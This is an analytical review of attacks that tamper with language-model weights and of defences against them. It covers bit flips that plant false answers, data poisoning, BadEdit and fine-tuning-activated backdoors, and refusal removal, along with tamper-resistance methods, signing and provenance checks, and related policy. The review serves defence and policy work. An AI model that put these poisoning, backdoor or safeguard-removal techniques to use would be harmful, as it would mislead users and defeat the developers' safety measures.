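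Some falsehoods are harder to plant this way than others. Making Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, took one flipped bit, but making it answer "Sakiko", a Japanese first name with no connection to the question, took eight. Planting unrelated answers to both questions took 32 bits and left the model with a reading-comprehension score of 0.52, compared with 0.76 after the attack with plausible answers. Side effects also depended on where the bits were. Llama scored 0.65 on school mathematics when the flips were confined to the last layer, but zero when the search could use any layer.

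The sceptics' premise fails for this attacker. Guo and colleagues assume someone who knows the model's weights and can compute gradients on a copy. That person could fine-tune the copy in any way they liked, but could not install the result by flipping fourteen bits. ROME would not help them either, because in Llama 3 8B an edit can change nearly all of the 59 million entries in the matrix that ROME rewrites (4,096 rows by 14,336 columns). The attack is an edit in the broad sense, because it makes a targeted change to one or two answers, but it uses a gradient-guided search and has little in common with the methods that most papers on editing attacks describe. It supports the claim that small weight changes can be a distinct threat, but not the claim that knowledge-editing tools create one.

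The attack also has practical limits. The attacker must run programs on the same machine as the model and know which memory cells are faulty. Guo and colleagues tested the physical bit flips on a desktop computer with an old processor and 8 gigabytes of memory, about half of what Qwen3-8B needs at 16 bits per weight. The change would disappear when the operator next loaded the model from disk. Until then, checking the model file's hash would not detect it, because the file would be intact.

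Large models usually run on GPUs, which have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced the first bit flips of this kind on an Nvidia GPU, an A6000. Up to eight flips were achieved, enough to lower a model's accuracy by up to 80%, but the attack did not control the model's answers. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) then used bit flips to corrupt the tables that record which program may use which part of GPU memory. This let an ordinary program read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other users' models.

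An attacker who can write anywhere in memory can overwrite the model with one they fine-tuned earlier, so the premise that anyone with the weights can fine-tune largely holds again. Installing the fine-tuned model need not mean writing more data than installing an edit. ROME rewrites one matrix, which takes up about 117 megabytes of Llama 3 8B's roughly 16 gigabytes, and the fine-tuning recipe that Yang and colleagues used for that model also changes a single matrix of the same size.

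Lin, Yan and colleagues assumed that the GPU's error correction, which detects and repairs flipped bits, was off. They found two cloud companies that rented out such GPUs with error correction off by default, probably because it can slow the GPU by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. They did not demonstrate the attack on the type of memory in most server GPUs. Error correction may not protect GPUs for long, because *GPUThor* (2026) presents a stronger form of Rowhammer that works on GPUs with error correction.

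### Attackers who never touch the weights

Many people who could influence a model have no access to its weights. Someone might contribute articles to a dataset that a company will later use for fine-tuning, or put false documents on websites that the company is likely to scrape. This is data poisoning, and the victim carries out the training. Such an attacker cannot use ROME, which requires access to the weights, and can change the weights only by influencing somebody else's fine-tuning.

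The backdoor experiments in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* suggest that poisoning 1% of the data can be enough for one backdoor while 10% is too little for another. The researchers also controlled the training settings, but a real data poisoner would have to guess them and could not test the finished model before release.

Researchers disagree about which kind of access is realistic. Guo and colleagues motivate their bit-flip attack partly by arguing that attackers may not have access to a model's training process. But when a company fine-tunes on text from the open web, attackers seem more likely to have access to training than to the hardware, because thousands of strangers can influence the data while very few can run a program on the company's servers.

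Data poisoning would also evade the verification that Youssef and colleagues propose for published models. If an outsider poisoned the dataset, an honest publisher would still describe the training accurately, and the model would pass the check. The check would, however, detect an edit made after training.

A customer of a fine-tuning service chooses the training examples but never receives the weights, which stay on the company's servers. Qi and colleagues were in this position when they attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo. Such a customer can build an application on the altered model but cannot publish the weights for others to download.

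## Do defences against fine-tuning also stop editing?

Most attackers who can edit a model can get much the same result by fine-tuning it. But if developers learned to release models that resist harmful fine-tuning, an attacker might get around the defence by editing. Editing could then be a separate problem for defenders even if it gives attackers no new capabilities.

Tamper resistance is a model's ability to withstand changes such as fine-tuning and editing. *TamperBench* (2026) counts any change to a model's weights or internal activations as tampering, which includes edits, but most defences target only fine-tuning. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) reported that nobody had yet built a specific defence against editing attacks. Even for fine-tuning, researchers have proposed dozens of defences, but it is hard to tell which ones work without a standard test.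 *TamperBench* tries to supply one by running nine attacks on 21 models.

### How tamper resistance works

Harmful fine-tuning changes the released weights in many small steps, and most tamper-resistance methods are designed to find starting weights from which those steps achieve little. ROME and the usual edit for removing refusals compute the weight change directly instead of taking small steps.

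One family of defences simulates attacks during safety training. Vaccine searches for the small disturbance to the model's internal representations that most damages its safe answers, then trains the model to give those answers despite the disturbance. TAR fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples and adjusts the original so that the attacked copy still tends to refuse. This takes a lot of compute, because TAR needs a new simulated attack for every step of the defence.

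*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a less expensive method called PATCHER. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and subtracts the original weights θ from the result. The difference, δ, is the "attack vector". PATCHER then trains the original for 1,000 steps to minimise

αL(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L(θ),

where L is the loss on safe answers and α is 0.5. The model has to answer safely both as it stands and with the attack vector added. PATCHER repeats the whole cycle 15 times. Because it reuses each attack vector for 1,000 steps, training took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training.

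The researchers then attacked a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights by fine-tuning all its weights on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. On one set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 18% of the time against PATCHER, 56% against ordinary safety training, 73% against Vaccine and 91% against TAR. But when the attacker used a different harmful dataset, the success rate against PATCHER rose to 71%, only five points lower than against ordinary safety training. A higher learning rate (the size of each training step) also weakened the defence considerably. The researchers tested only forms of fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether PATCHER would withstand an edit. An edit also changes the weights, so PATCHER could in principle train against it, but the attack vectors it trained on came only from harmful fine-tuning.

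SEAM depends even more directly on gradients. It arranges the weights so that a step toward harmful answers is also a step away from good answers to ordinary questions, so harmful fine-tuning ruins the model. An edit that doesn't follow the harmful gradient shouldn't trigger this damage.

Another defence, RepNoise, trains the model so that harmful text produces activations resembling random noise, which should leave an attacker with little to build on. If it really removed the harmful information, it should also work against an edit that only removes refusals. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* warns that a slightly different type of harmful data, or a small change in the learning rate, can make the defence nearly useless.

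BackdoorAlign ties safe behaviour to a secret prefix, in effect using a backdoor for protection. A company that offers fine-tuning adds a few safety examples to the customer's data, each beginning with the same secret string of random tokens. It then puts that string in front of every request, which prompts the model to behave safely. Eleven safety examples were enough to restore safety almost to its original level. The method suits a service that controls the model's input, but someone who runs an open-weight model themselves can leave the prefix out.

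These defences mostly protect refusals, and they probably wouldn't stop someone from planting a false claim by either editing or fine-tuning. Training treats the claim that vaccines contain microchips like any other new fact, and PATCHER is meant to leave the model able to learn from ordinary fine-tuning. The difference between editing and fine-tuning is therefore more likely to matter for removing refusals than for planting misinformation.

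### Three defences against BadEdit

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested whether these defences also work against editing. The researchers applied Vaccine, BackdoorAlign or RepNoise to three base models, then tried to insert a backdoor with BadEdit. BadEdit had already worked poorly on the undefended models. The table shows the attack success rate and, in brackets, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The BackdoorAlign figures are for inputs without the secret prefix.

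| Model and task | No defence | Vaccine | BackdoorAlign | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, film reviews | 20.7% (62%) | 40.0% (49%) | 2.9% (50%) | 4.5% (52%) |
| Llama 1B, news | 0% (29%) | 12.5% (35%) | 14.8% (34%) | 0% (39%) |
| Llama 3B, film reviews | 1.7% (50%) | 19.0% (56%) | 1.0% (54%) | 0.9% (49%) |
| Llama 3B, news | 40.0% (32%) | 9.5% (13%) | 0% (22%) | 40.0% (27%) |
| Qwen 4B, film reviews | 10.9% (82%) | 3.6% (87%) | 7.1% (87%) | 4.9% (89%) |
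| Qwen 4B, news | 0% (52%) | 0% (55%) | 0% (53%) | 0% (69%) |

The most striking results were mixed. On news stories with the larger Llama, BackdoorAlign cut the success rate from 40% to zero, while RepNoise left it at 40%. On film reviews with the smaller Llama, Vaccine raised the rate from 21% to 40%. The researchers suggest that Vaccine may change the weights in a way that happens to make BadEdit's formula work better.

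Very little follows from these numbers. The larger Llama did slightly worse than guessing on news stories after BackdoorAlign, and the smaller Llama did about as well as guessing on film reviews after Vaccine. The news figures also seem to rest on very few stories. All the accuracies are consistent with a test set of 167 stories. The success rate is measured on only some of the stories that the model got right, so 40% could mean as few as two out of five.

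Qwen on film reviews is the only case where the model could clearly do the task and the attack had some effect. All three defences lowered the attack's success rate, but it was only 11% without them.

The experiment also lacks two controls. The first is a model given the same amount of harmless extra training before the edit. Adding the secret prefix changed BackdoorAlign's results by at most 3.7 points. The researchers infer that the protection came mainly from how the extra training had shifted the weights, and other training might have given the same protection. The second is a backdoor with the same target, inserted into the same defended models by fine-tuning. Without it, we can't tell whether the defences work worse against editing than against fine-tuning.

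### Defending against the edit itself

The evidence on refusal removal is clearer. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* found that defences built against fine-tuning gave limited protection against a direct weight edit, although TAR resisted the edit much better than SEAM.

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence against that kind of edit. The training simulates the edit and teaches the model to give plausible but wrong answers to hazardous requests once its refusals are removed. Separate training objectives keep the unedited model refusing and behaving normally. Seven of the eight models met criteria Russinovich set in advance. In those seven, 51% to 90% of the edited model's answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal error, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in edited models without the defence.

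A harmless side experiment shows why the type of simulated attack matters. Russinovich trained a Qwen model to produce a marker phrase on certain prompts. After ordinary training, the phrase appeared in 78% of responses before the edit and 0.14% after it. When the training simulated the edit, those figures were 0.55% and 99.98%. Behaviour that a developer trains into the unedited model can disappear when someone edits the model, unless the training takes the edit into account.

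This defence fails if an undefended copy of the same model is public. An attacker can also recover some correct answers by sampling the model many times. Russinovich's threat model excludes attackers who fine-tune on correct hazardous information.

### Checking where the weights came from

Other defences work regardless of how the attacker changed the weights.

| Defence | Whom it can stop | Whom it misses |
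|---|---|---|
| Checksum from a trusted source | Someone who alters or swaps the file in storage or during download | A malicious publisher, or someone who can also change the checksum |
| Signature | Someone who passes off an altered copy as the developer's, even if they control the storage | A malicious publisher who signs their own model, or someone with a stolen key |
| Verified record of updates | A publisher who hides an edit or extra training | An outsider who poisoned the data an honest publisher used |
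| Removing dangerous knowledge before release | Someone who removes refusals to get at that knowledge | Someone who supplies the knowledge, or plants a falsehood or backdoor |

A checksum is a file's hash, published so that users can check their copy against it. An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the checksum, so a checksum is only as trustworthy as its source. A signature ties the hashes to an identity. With Sigstore, a signing system that *Sentry* (2025) describes, the publisher logs in to prove who they are, signs the files and leaves an entry in a public log. The user then checks that the signature matches the files and comes from the expected publisher. This check would have caught the PoisonGPT model for users who insisted on the real developer's signature, but not for users who mistook the lookalike account for the developer.

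Companies have begun to sign models, but the software that runs them often doesn't check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) notes that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but users have to enforce the check manually when they deploy them. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model during download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, so the extra computation is little reason to skip the check. The proposed check runs once, when the model starts, so it would miss a later change such as a bit flip in memory.

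Signing only the weights is also not enough, because it would miss the malicious chat templates found on Hugging Face. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers often leave templates and configuration files unsigned, and that signing and checking the whole release would block the attack it studies.

The developer's signature doesn't cover the compressed copies that many people run. Whoever compressed the model can sign the copy, but that only proves who published it. To show that nobody edited the model before compressing it, someone has to repeat the compression from the original weights and get an identical file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. None recorded enough about the software and hardware settings for an outsider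 to reproduce the file from the record alone.

The obstacle is mostly poor record-keeping. For four of these repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing details and reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. An approximate match isn't good enough, because their statistical test could distinguish randomly placed tampering from the harmless differences between computers only when there was enough of it, and the test missed a small targeted change. Even an exact match proves only that nobody tampered with the model during compression, so it would not reveal an edit already present in the source weights.

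Verified records would extend this kind of check to every change in a model's history. Liu and Tsai describe a draft standard that records hashes of the source weights, the compressed file and the compression tool. Such records help trace a model, but a dishonest publisher can leave out a step, so someone still has to verify that the recorded steps produce the published weights. This is feasible for compression but much harder for fine-tuning, for the reasons Zingg and colleagues give.

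A verified copy of the original model is also useful after an attack. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* reports that weight edits are difficult to undo without access to it. An organisation with a clean copy can replace the edited model without having to find out what the edit changed.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Signatures can't stop someone from downloading a genuine model and altering it for their own use. A developer can instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material, so that removing its refusals reveals little. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents by excluding any that contained at least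 two terms from a list. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of material they had filtered out, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models still had much less knowledge of it than the unfiltered model, and they withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with earlier safeguards. The attack took about 34 GPU-hours, whereas removing refusals from Llama 3 8B had taken five minutes on one GPU.

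The researchers didn't test knowledge edits, but filtering should hold up reasonably well against them, because someone editing the model has to know the facts already, whether they write them in one by one or in batches. Filtering protects less well when the user supplies the information in the prompt. The filtered models could answer questions about a dangerous topic when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passages may not need the model much.

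Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. For a model with about a billion weights, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to make it predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The attacker needed only 0.10 million tokens against filtering alone, and 0.15 million against a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

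The improvement is twentyfold, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. Filtering also looks much weaker here than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. This may be partly because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, while O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. When Glarou and Jaggi tested the models on medical questions at the end of the attack, the one trained with the extra steps still did worse than the filtered one.

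Deciding what to remove is hard when the same knowledge has good and bad uses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges this problem but still considers filtering the safer option while finished models lack robust safeguards. Developers of biological models also use filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, whose training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Fine-tuning on those genomes can improve some of the capabilities the developers wanted to limit.

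Filtering training data comes too late for models that are already public. It also can't prevent someone from planting a false claim, because the attacker supplies the content. An edit or a fine-tune could still teach a model trained without any virology to claim that vaccines contain microchips.

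## How do threat models and policies for open weights treat editing?

Few threat models give editing its own category. Security catalogues mostly list it under tampering or poisoning, together with malicious fine-tuning, while governments and developers worry more about what a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. When a document does list editing separately, the reason is often how the document is organized, so a separate heading is weak evidence that editing is a distinct threat.

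### Two surveys, two places for editing

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* sorts attackers by what they can reach:

- the training data, which is the most common assumption in the research it covers;
- the weights themselves, which the attacker can read and change;
- an adapter, such as a LoRA file, which the attacker publishes for others to merge into their models;
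- a fine-tuning service, where the attacker uploads examples and sees only the resulting model's output.

Editing and fine-tuning a downloaded model belong in the same category because both require access to the weights. This grouping fits the sceptics' view. If access is what matters, controlling who can change a model and checking it before use are more important than which method an attacker chooses.

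The same survey also describes attacks that need the weights but have little to do with ROME. In one, the attacker releases a model that behaves normally until a user compresses it to run on a local computer. Gloaguen and colleagues built a backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning switches on. They trained the model to keep its outputs close to the original's, to show the bad behaviour after a simulated round of the victim's fine-tuning, and to do so across different training settings. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's data. They tested models of up to 3 billion weights, and the attack worked much less well when the user's task conflicted with the hidden behaviour.

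This could be more useful than an edit to a publisher of poisoned models, because later fine-tuning often erases edited facts but activates this attack. A third attack targets privacy. Before release, the attacker makes the model memorise certain records. After the victim fine-tunes it, the model still predicts the records that were in the victim's data well but has partly forgotten the others. The attacker can query the fine-tuned model to learn which records the victim used. All of these attacks depend on gradient training, so the most novel threats from people with access to the weights don't come from editing methods.

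*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* covers a model's life from data collection to commercial use, and has a separate section on editing and unlearning (making a model forget something). By its count, only 6 of 25 earlier surveys covered editing. That gap is a reasonable argument for more research, but the survey includes the section because deployed models need updates, which editing can supply. The survey also acknowledges that editing and unlearning methods overlap considerably, and says it separates the two to help readers find their own field.

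Sorting threats by the attacker's access makes it easy to miss that a defence against gradient training may fail against a direct edit. Sorting them by technique draws attention to that problem, but it can also lead researchers to build a defence against editing that an attacker avoids by fine-tuning.

### Security catalogues

OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, comes closest to naming editing as a threat. Its *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* warns that attackers can create harmful models with poisoned datasets or with "direct model tampering", such as ROME. One of its scenarios is PoisonGPT, the model edited to say that Yuri Gagarin walked on the moon. In the next, someone fine-tunes a model to remove safety features and do well on insurance tasks. The model scores highly on safety benchmarks but misbehaves on narrow triggers.

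OWASP thus treats editing and fine-tuning as two ways to produce the same kind of bad download. For both, it advises users to get models from verifiable sources, check signatures and file hashes, and test a model on the tasks they intend to use it for, because an attacker can tune it to pass published benchmarks.

OWASP describes PoisonGPT as an actual attack that bypassed Hugging Face's safety features. That overstates the attack. Huynh and Hardouin, who made the model, wrote that the site could introduce benchmark tests at upload, so there may have been no such check to bypass. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, also includes their demonstration in its case collection and classes it as an exercise.

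OWASP covers poisoning in a separate entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, which defines it as manipulating data for pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding (turning text into vectors). An edit needs no poisoned dataset, which may explain why OWASP lists ROME under supply chain instead. The boundary is a little arbitrary, since the person who downloads the model faces the same danger either way.

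MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) catalogues attacks on AI systems by the attacker's aims and the techniques that serve them. Its technique *Manipulate AI Model* covers changing a model's weights, changing its architecture and hiding malicious software in its files. Within that technique, *Poison AI Model* lists direct manipulation of the weights, training on poisoned data and further fine-tuning as alternative ways to reach the same result, and notes that the change may affect only "targeted topics, concepts, or facts". MITRE therefore recognises that an attacker may aim to plant a narrow falsehood, but does not tie that aim to editing.

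Editing tools do appear in MITRE's case studies. PromptRiskDB's copy of one, *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, describes a researcher who impersonated organisations on the site. The researcher obtained EasyEdit, a free editing library, and showed that it could put false facts into a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The case study describes financial or reputational harm to a company only as something that "could occur". It demonstrates again that editing works, but it doesn't show that the researcher needed an edit rather than a fine-tune.

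A model changed in this way also counts as what MITRE calls a persistent change in the system. In MITRE's scheme, persistence means that attackers keep their foothold through events such as restarts and changed passwords. An edited file is persistent in this sense because it survives a restart, but the edit may not survive further training. Bit flips in memory do not survive even a restart, because reloading the model removes them.

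MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* covers the next step, in which the attacker uploads a new model or an altered version of an existing open one, again regardless of how it was altered. RAND's *Model Manipulation* takes a similar approach, listing the ways an attacker might get in: compromised components, insiders, stolen credentials and tampered packaging. In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST, the American standards institute, defines model poisoning as attacks that directly modify a trained model to insert malicious behaviour. Both a malicious ROME edit and a malicious fine-tune of a finished model fit that definition.

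These groupings suit an organisation deciding whether to trust a file. They are less helpful to a developer who wants to release weights that resist tampering, because TAR and SEAM, two safeguards against harmful fine-tuning, did not hold up equally well against a direct edit. To test such a safeguard, the developer needs the category divided by tampering method.

### Reports on open weights

OWASP and MITRE mainly consider the risk to people who might receive a bad model, while government reports on open weights more often cover what someone could do with a good model after downloading it.

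In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found insufficient evidence to show either that restrictions on widely available model weights were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Its assessment focused on marginal risk, mainly whether releasing the weights gives people dangerous abilities they would otherwise lack. An edit that plants one false claim would hardly affect the answer. The report also dealt with powerful general-purpose models, which the executive order behind it described as having at least tens of billions of weights, while most editing experiments use much smaller models.

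The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives three reasons why open-weight models are harder to manage than closed ones: developers cannot recall them, users can remove their safeguards more easily, and people can run them where nobody is monitoring. Editing is one way to remove safeguards, but all three reasons would apply without it.

Researchers who work on technical protections for open weights also tend to use the broad term "tampering". Their goals include curating training data so that models never learn harmful skills, making models resist changes, and testing how dangerous a model becomes after someone changes it. These goals can cover editing without treating it as a separate problem, but whether they do in practice depends on which attacks the researchers run.

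### What developers test before release

A developer who releases weights can't rely on the model's refusals, so testing only the finished model would understate the risk. Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity to simulate an attacker, a procedure it called malicious fine-tuning.

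For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model as a coding agent on hacking exercises. The maliciously trained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company classed as below high capability. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. OpenAI cited these results in deciding to release the weights.

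This is a fairly direct test of marginal risk, but it depends on the strength of the simulated attack. If a well-funded attacker could get more out of the model than OpenAI did, the test understated the danger. Outside tools also improve after release, when the developer can no longer remake the release decision.

An editing test would add little to this measurement. Abliteration only removes refusals, while reinforcement learning can both remove them and build skill, so a competent fine-tune should give a higher estimate of the worst case. Inserting facts one by one with ROME is an even less promising way to build skill, because the attacker would have to know all the facts in advance.

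Developers still have two good reasons to test edits before release. One is that it's worth knowing what ordinary users will have within a week of release, as well as the worst case. Many people who want an uncensored model use an automated editing tool, so developers should run that sort of tool on the model to find out. The test requires few resources, but it should cover several methods because their results on the same model can differ widely.

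The other reason applies to any developer who claims that a model resists tampering. Resistance to harmful fine-tuning doesn't guarantee resistance to a direct edit, so the developer needs to test the model against each, and preferably against both in sequence. Testing the unedited model is no substitute, as Russinovich's marker-phrase experiment showed.

A developer learns little about planted falsehoods from either kind of test. Someone who downloads the model can choose any claim to insert, and the developer already knows that both editing and fine-tuning can insert it. A check on the altered copy would help the eventual user, but that copy doesn't exist yet when the developer runs its tests.

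### Rules based on training compute

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as documenting the model and having a policy on copyright. Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider, with duties that cover only the modification. As an indicative threshold, guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 treat the modifier as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

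The threshold is very high compared with any attack discussed here. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at 6 arithmetic operations per weight per token. Llama 3 8B has about 8 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. To reach it by fine-tuning all the weights, someone would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens.

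The table compares this with several changes to the same model. The ROME figure assumes 20 optimisation steps on 500 tokens each. The standard setup runs 44 million tokens through the model to estimate the matrix C, which takes 2 operations per weight per token because it involves no training. The refusal-removal figure is the most operations an A100 could perform in the five minutes *Badllama 3* needed. The synthetic-document figure assumes 500 tokens for each of the 80,000 texts in Slocum and colleagues' recipe. The last row is the amount of training O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models.

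| Change to Llama 3 8B | Operations | How many times below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One ROME edit, with C already available | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 500 million |
| Refusal removal by fine-tuning | At most 9 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 million |
| One ROME edit, including the standard setup | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 340,000 |
| One false claim by synthetic document fine-tuning | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 125,000 |
| Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 17,000 |

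Several of these figures are rough, but a tenfold error would not change the conclusion. Reaching the threshold would take about 500 million ROME edits, and ROME had stopped working on three similar models after 1,000.

When people who modify a model do not know how much computation its developer used, the guidelines instead use a third of 10²⁵ operations for the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others. Even the lower figure, about 3.3 × 10²², is more than 2,000 times the amount in the last row of the table.

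So the rule misses both malicious editing and malicious fine-tuning, and lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this. A five-minute fine-tune that removes refusals uses about as much computation as one that teaches a model to write in a company's house style. Computation is a rough guide to how much more capable a model has become, but it has almost no connection with whether somebody has planted false information in it.

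Article 15 of the Act, which concerns the security of high-risk AI systems, is more relevant. Youssef and colleagues complain that institutions neglect editing, but they make an exception for this article. It calls for measures against attacks on training data and on the pre-trained components a system uses. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are generally classed as high-risk, so the bank with the backdoored loan model would have to consider this danger. The duty falls on the system's provider and doesn't depend on the amount of computation or on how the attacker altered the weights. It would give less protection to a journalist who runs a tampered model at home to summarise the news.

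### Why other risks rank higher

OWASP's latest list gives some idea of where model tampering ranks among the risks to applications. For the first time, OWASP (2026) combined expert opinion with records of real incidents. The community vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

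In OWASP's LLM Top 10, supply chain risks fell from third place to fourth, and data and model poisoning fell from fourth to fifth. Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency rank above both. The poisoning entry now also covers the subversion of fine-tuning. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* describes poisoning as the corruption of data or model files, which is broad enough to include an edited model.

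There is a strong case for ranking prompt injection first, because an attacker only has to place instructions where a model will read them, such as a web page or an email, while someone who edits a model must also get the victim to install it. HackerDNA notes that OWASP knows of no reliable way to prevent prompt injection. Excessive agency, giving a model more tools or permissions than its task requires, rose from sixth place to third because companies now let models take actions. It determines how much damage a bad output can do, whether that output comes from an injected prompt, an edit or an ordinary mistake.

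Editing also isn't the most obvious supply chain attack. Some model files can run any program the attacker chooses as soon as someone loads them. That gives the attacker control of a computer, which is easier to make money from than a false answer about a moon landing. Criminals on Hugging Face have mostly tried to get this kind of control.

The incident data probably undercounts editing, by an unknown amount. Invicti reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incident data alone, and that OWASP attributes this to successful defences. Planted falsehoods could instead be missing from the records because nobody looked for them. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. Someone reporting a false medical answer from an edited model would probably file it under misinformation, as an ordinary error, unless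 someone had compared the weights.

That possibility is a reason to investigate more false answers, but it can't justify moving editing up the list, because a falsehood planted by fine-tuning would be hidden in the same category. OWASP's general advice, as Invicti quotes it, is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit what happens when one is. For the bank, a person or a separate program could check each loan before the money goes out, which would limit the harm from a backdoor however the attacker had planted it. An equivalent safeguard is harder to identify for someone who asks a model about a vaccine and believes the answer.
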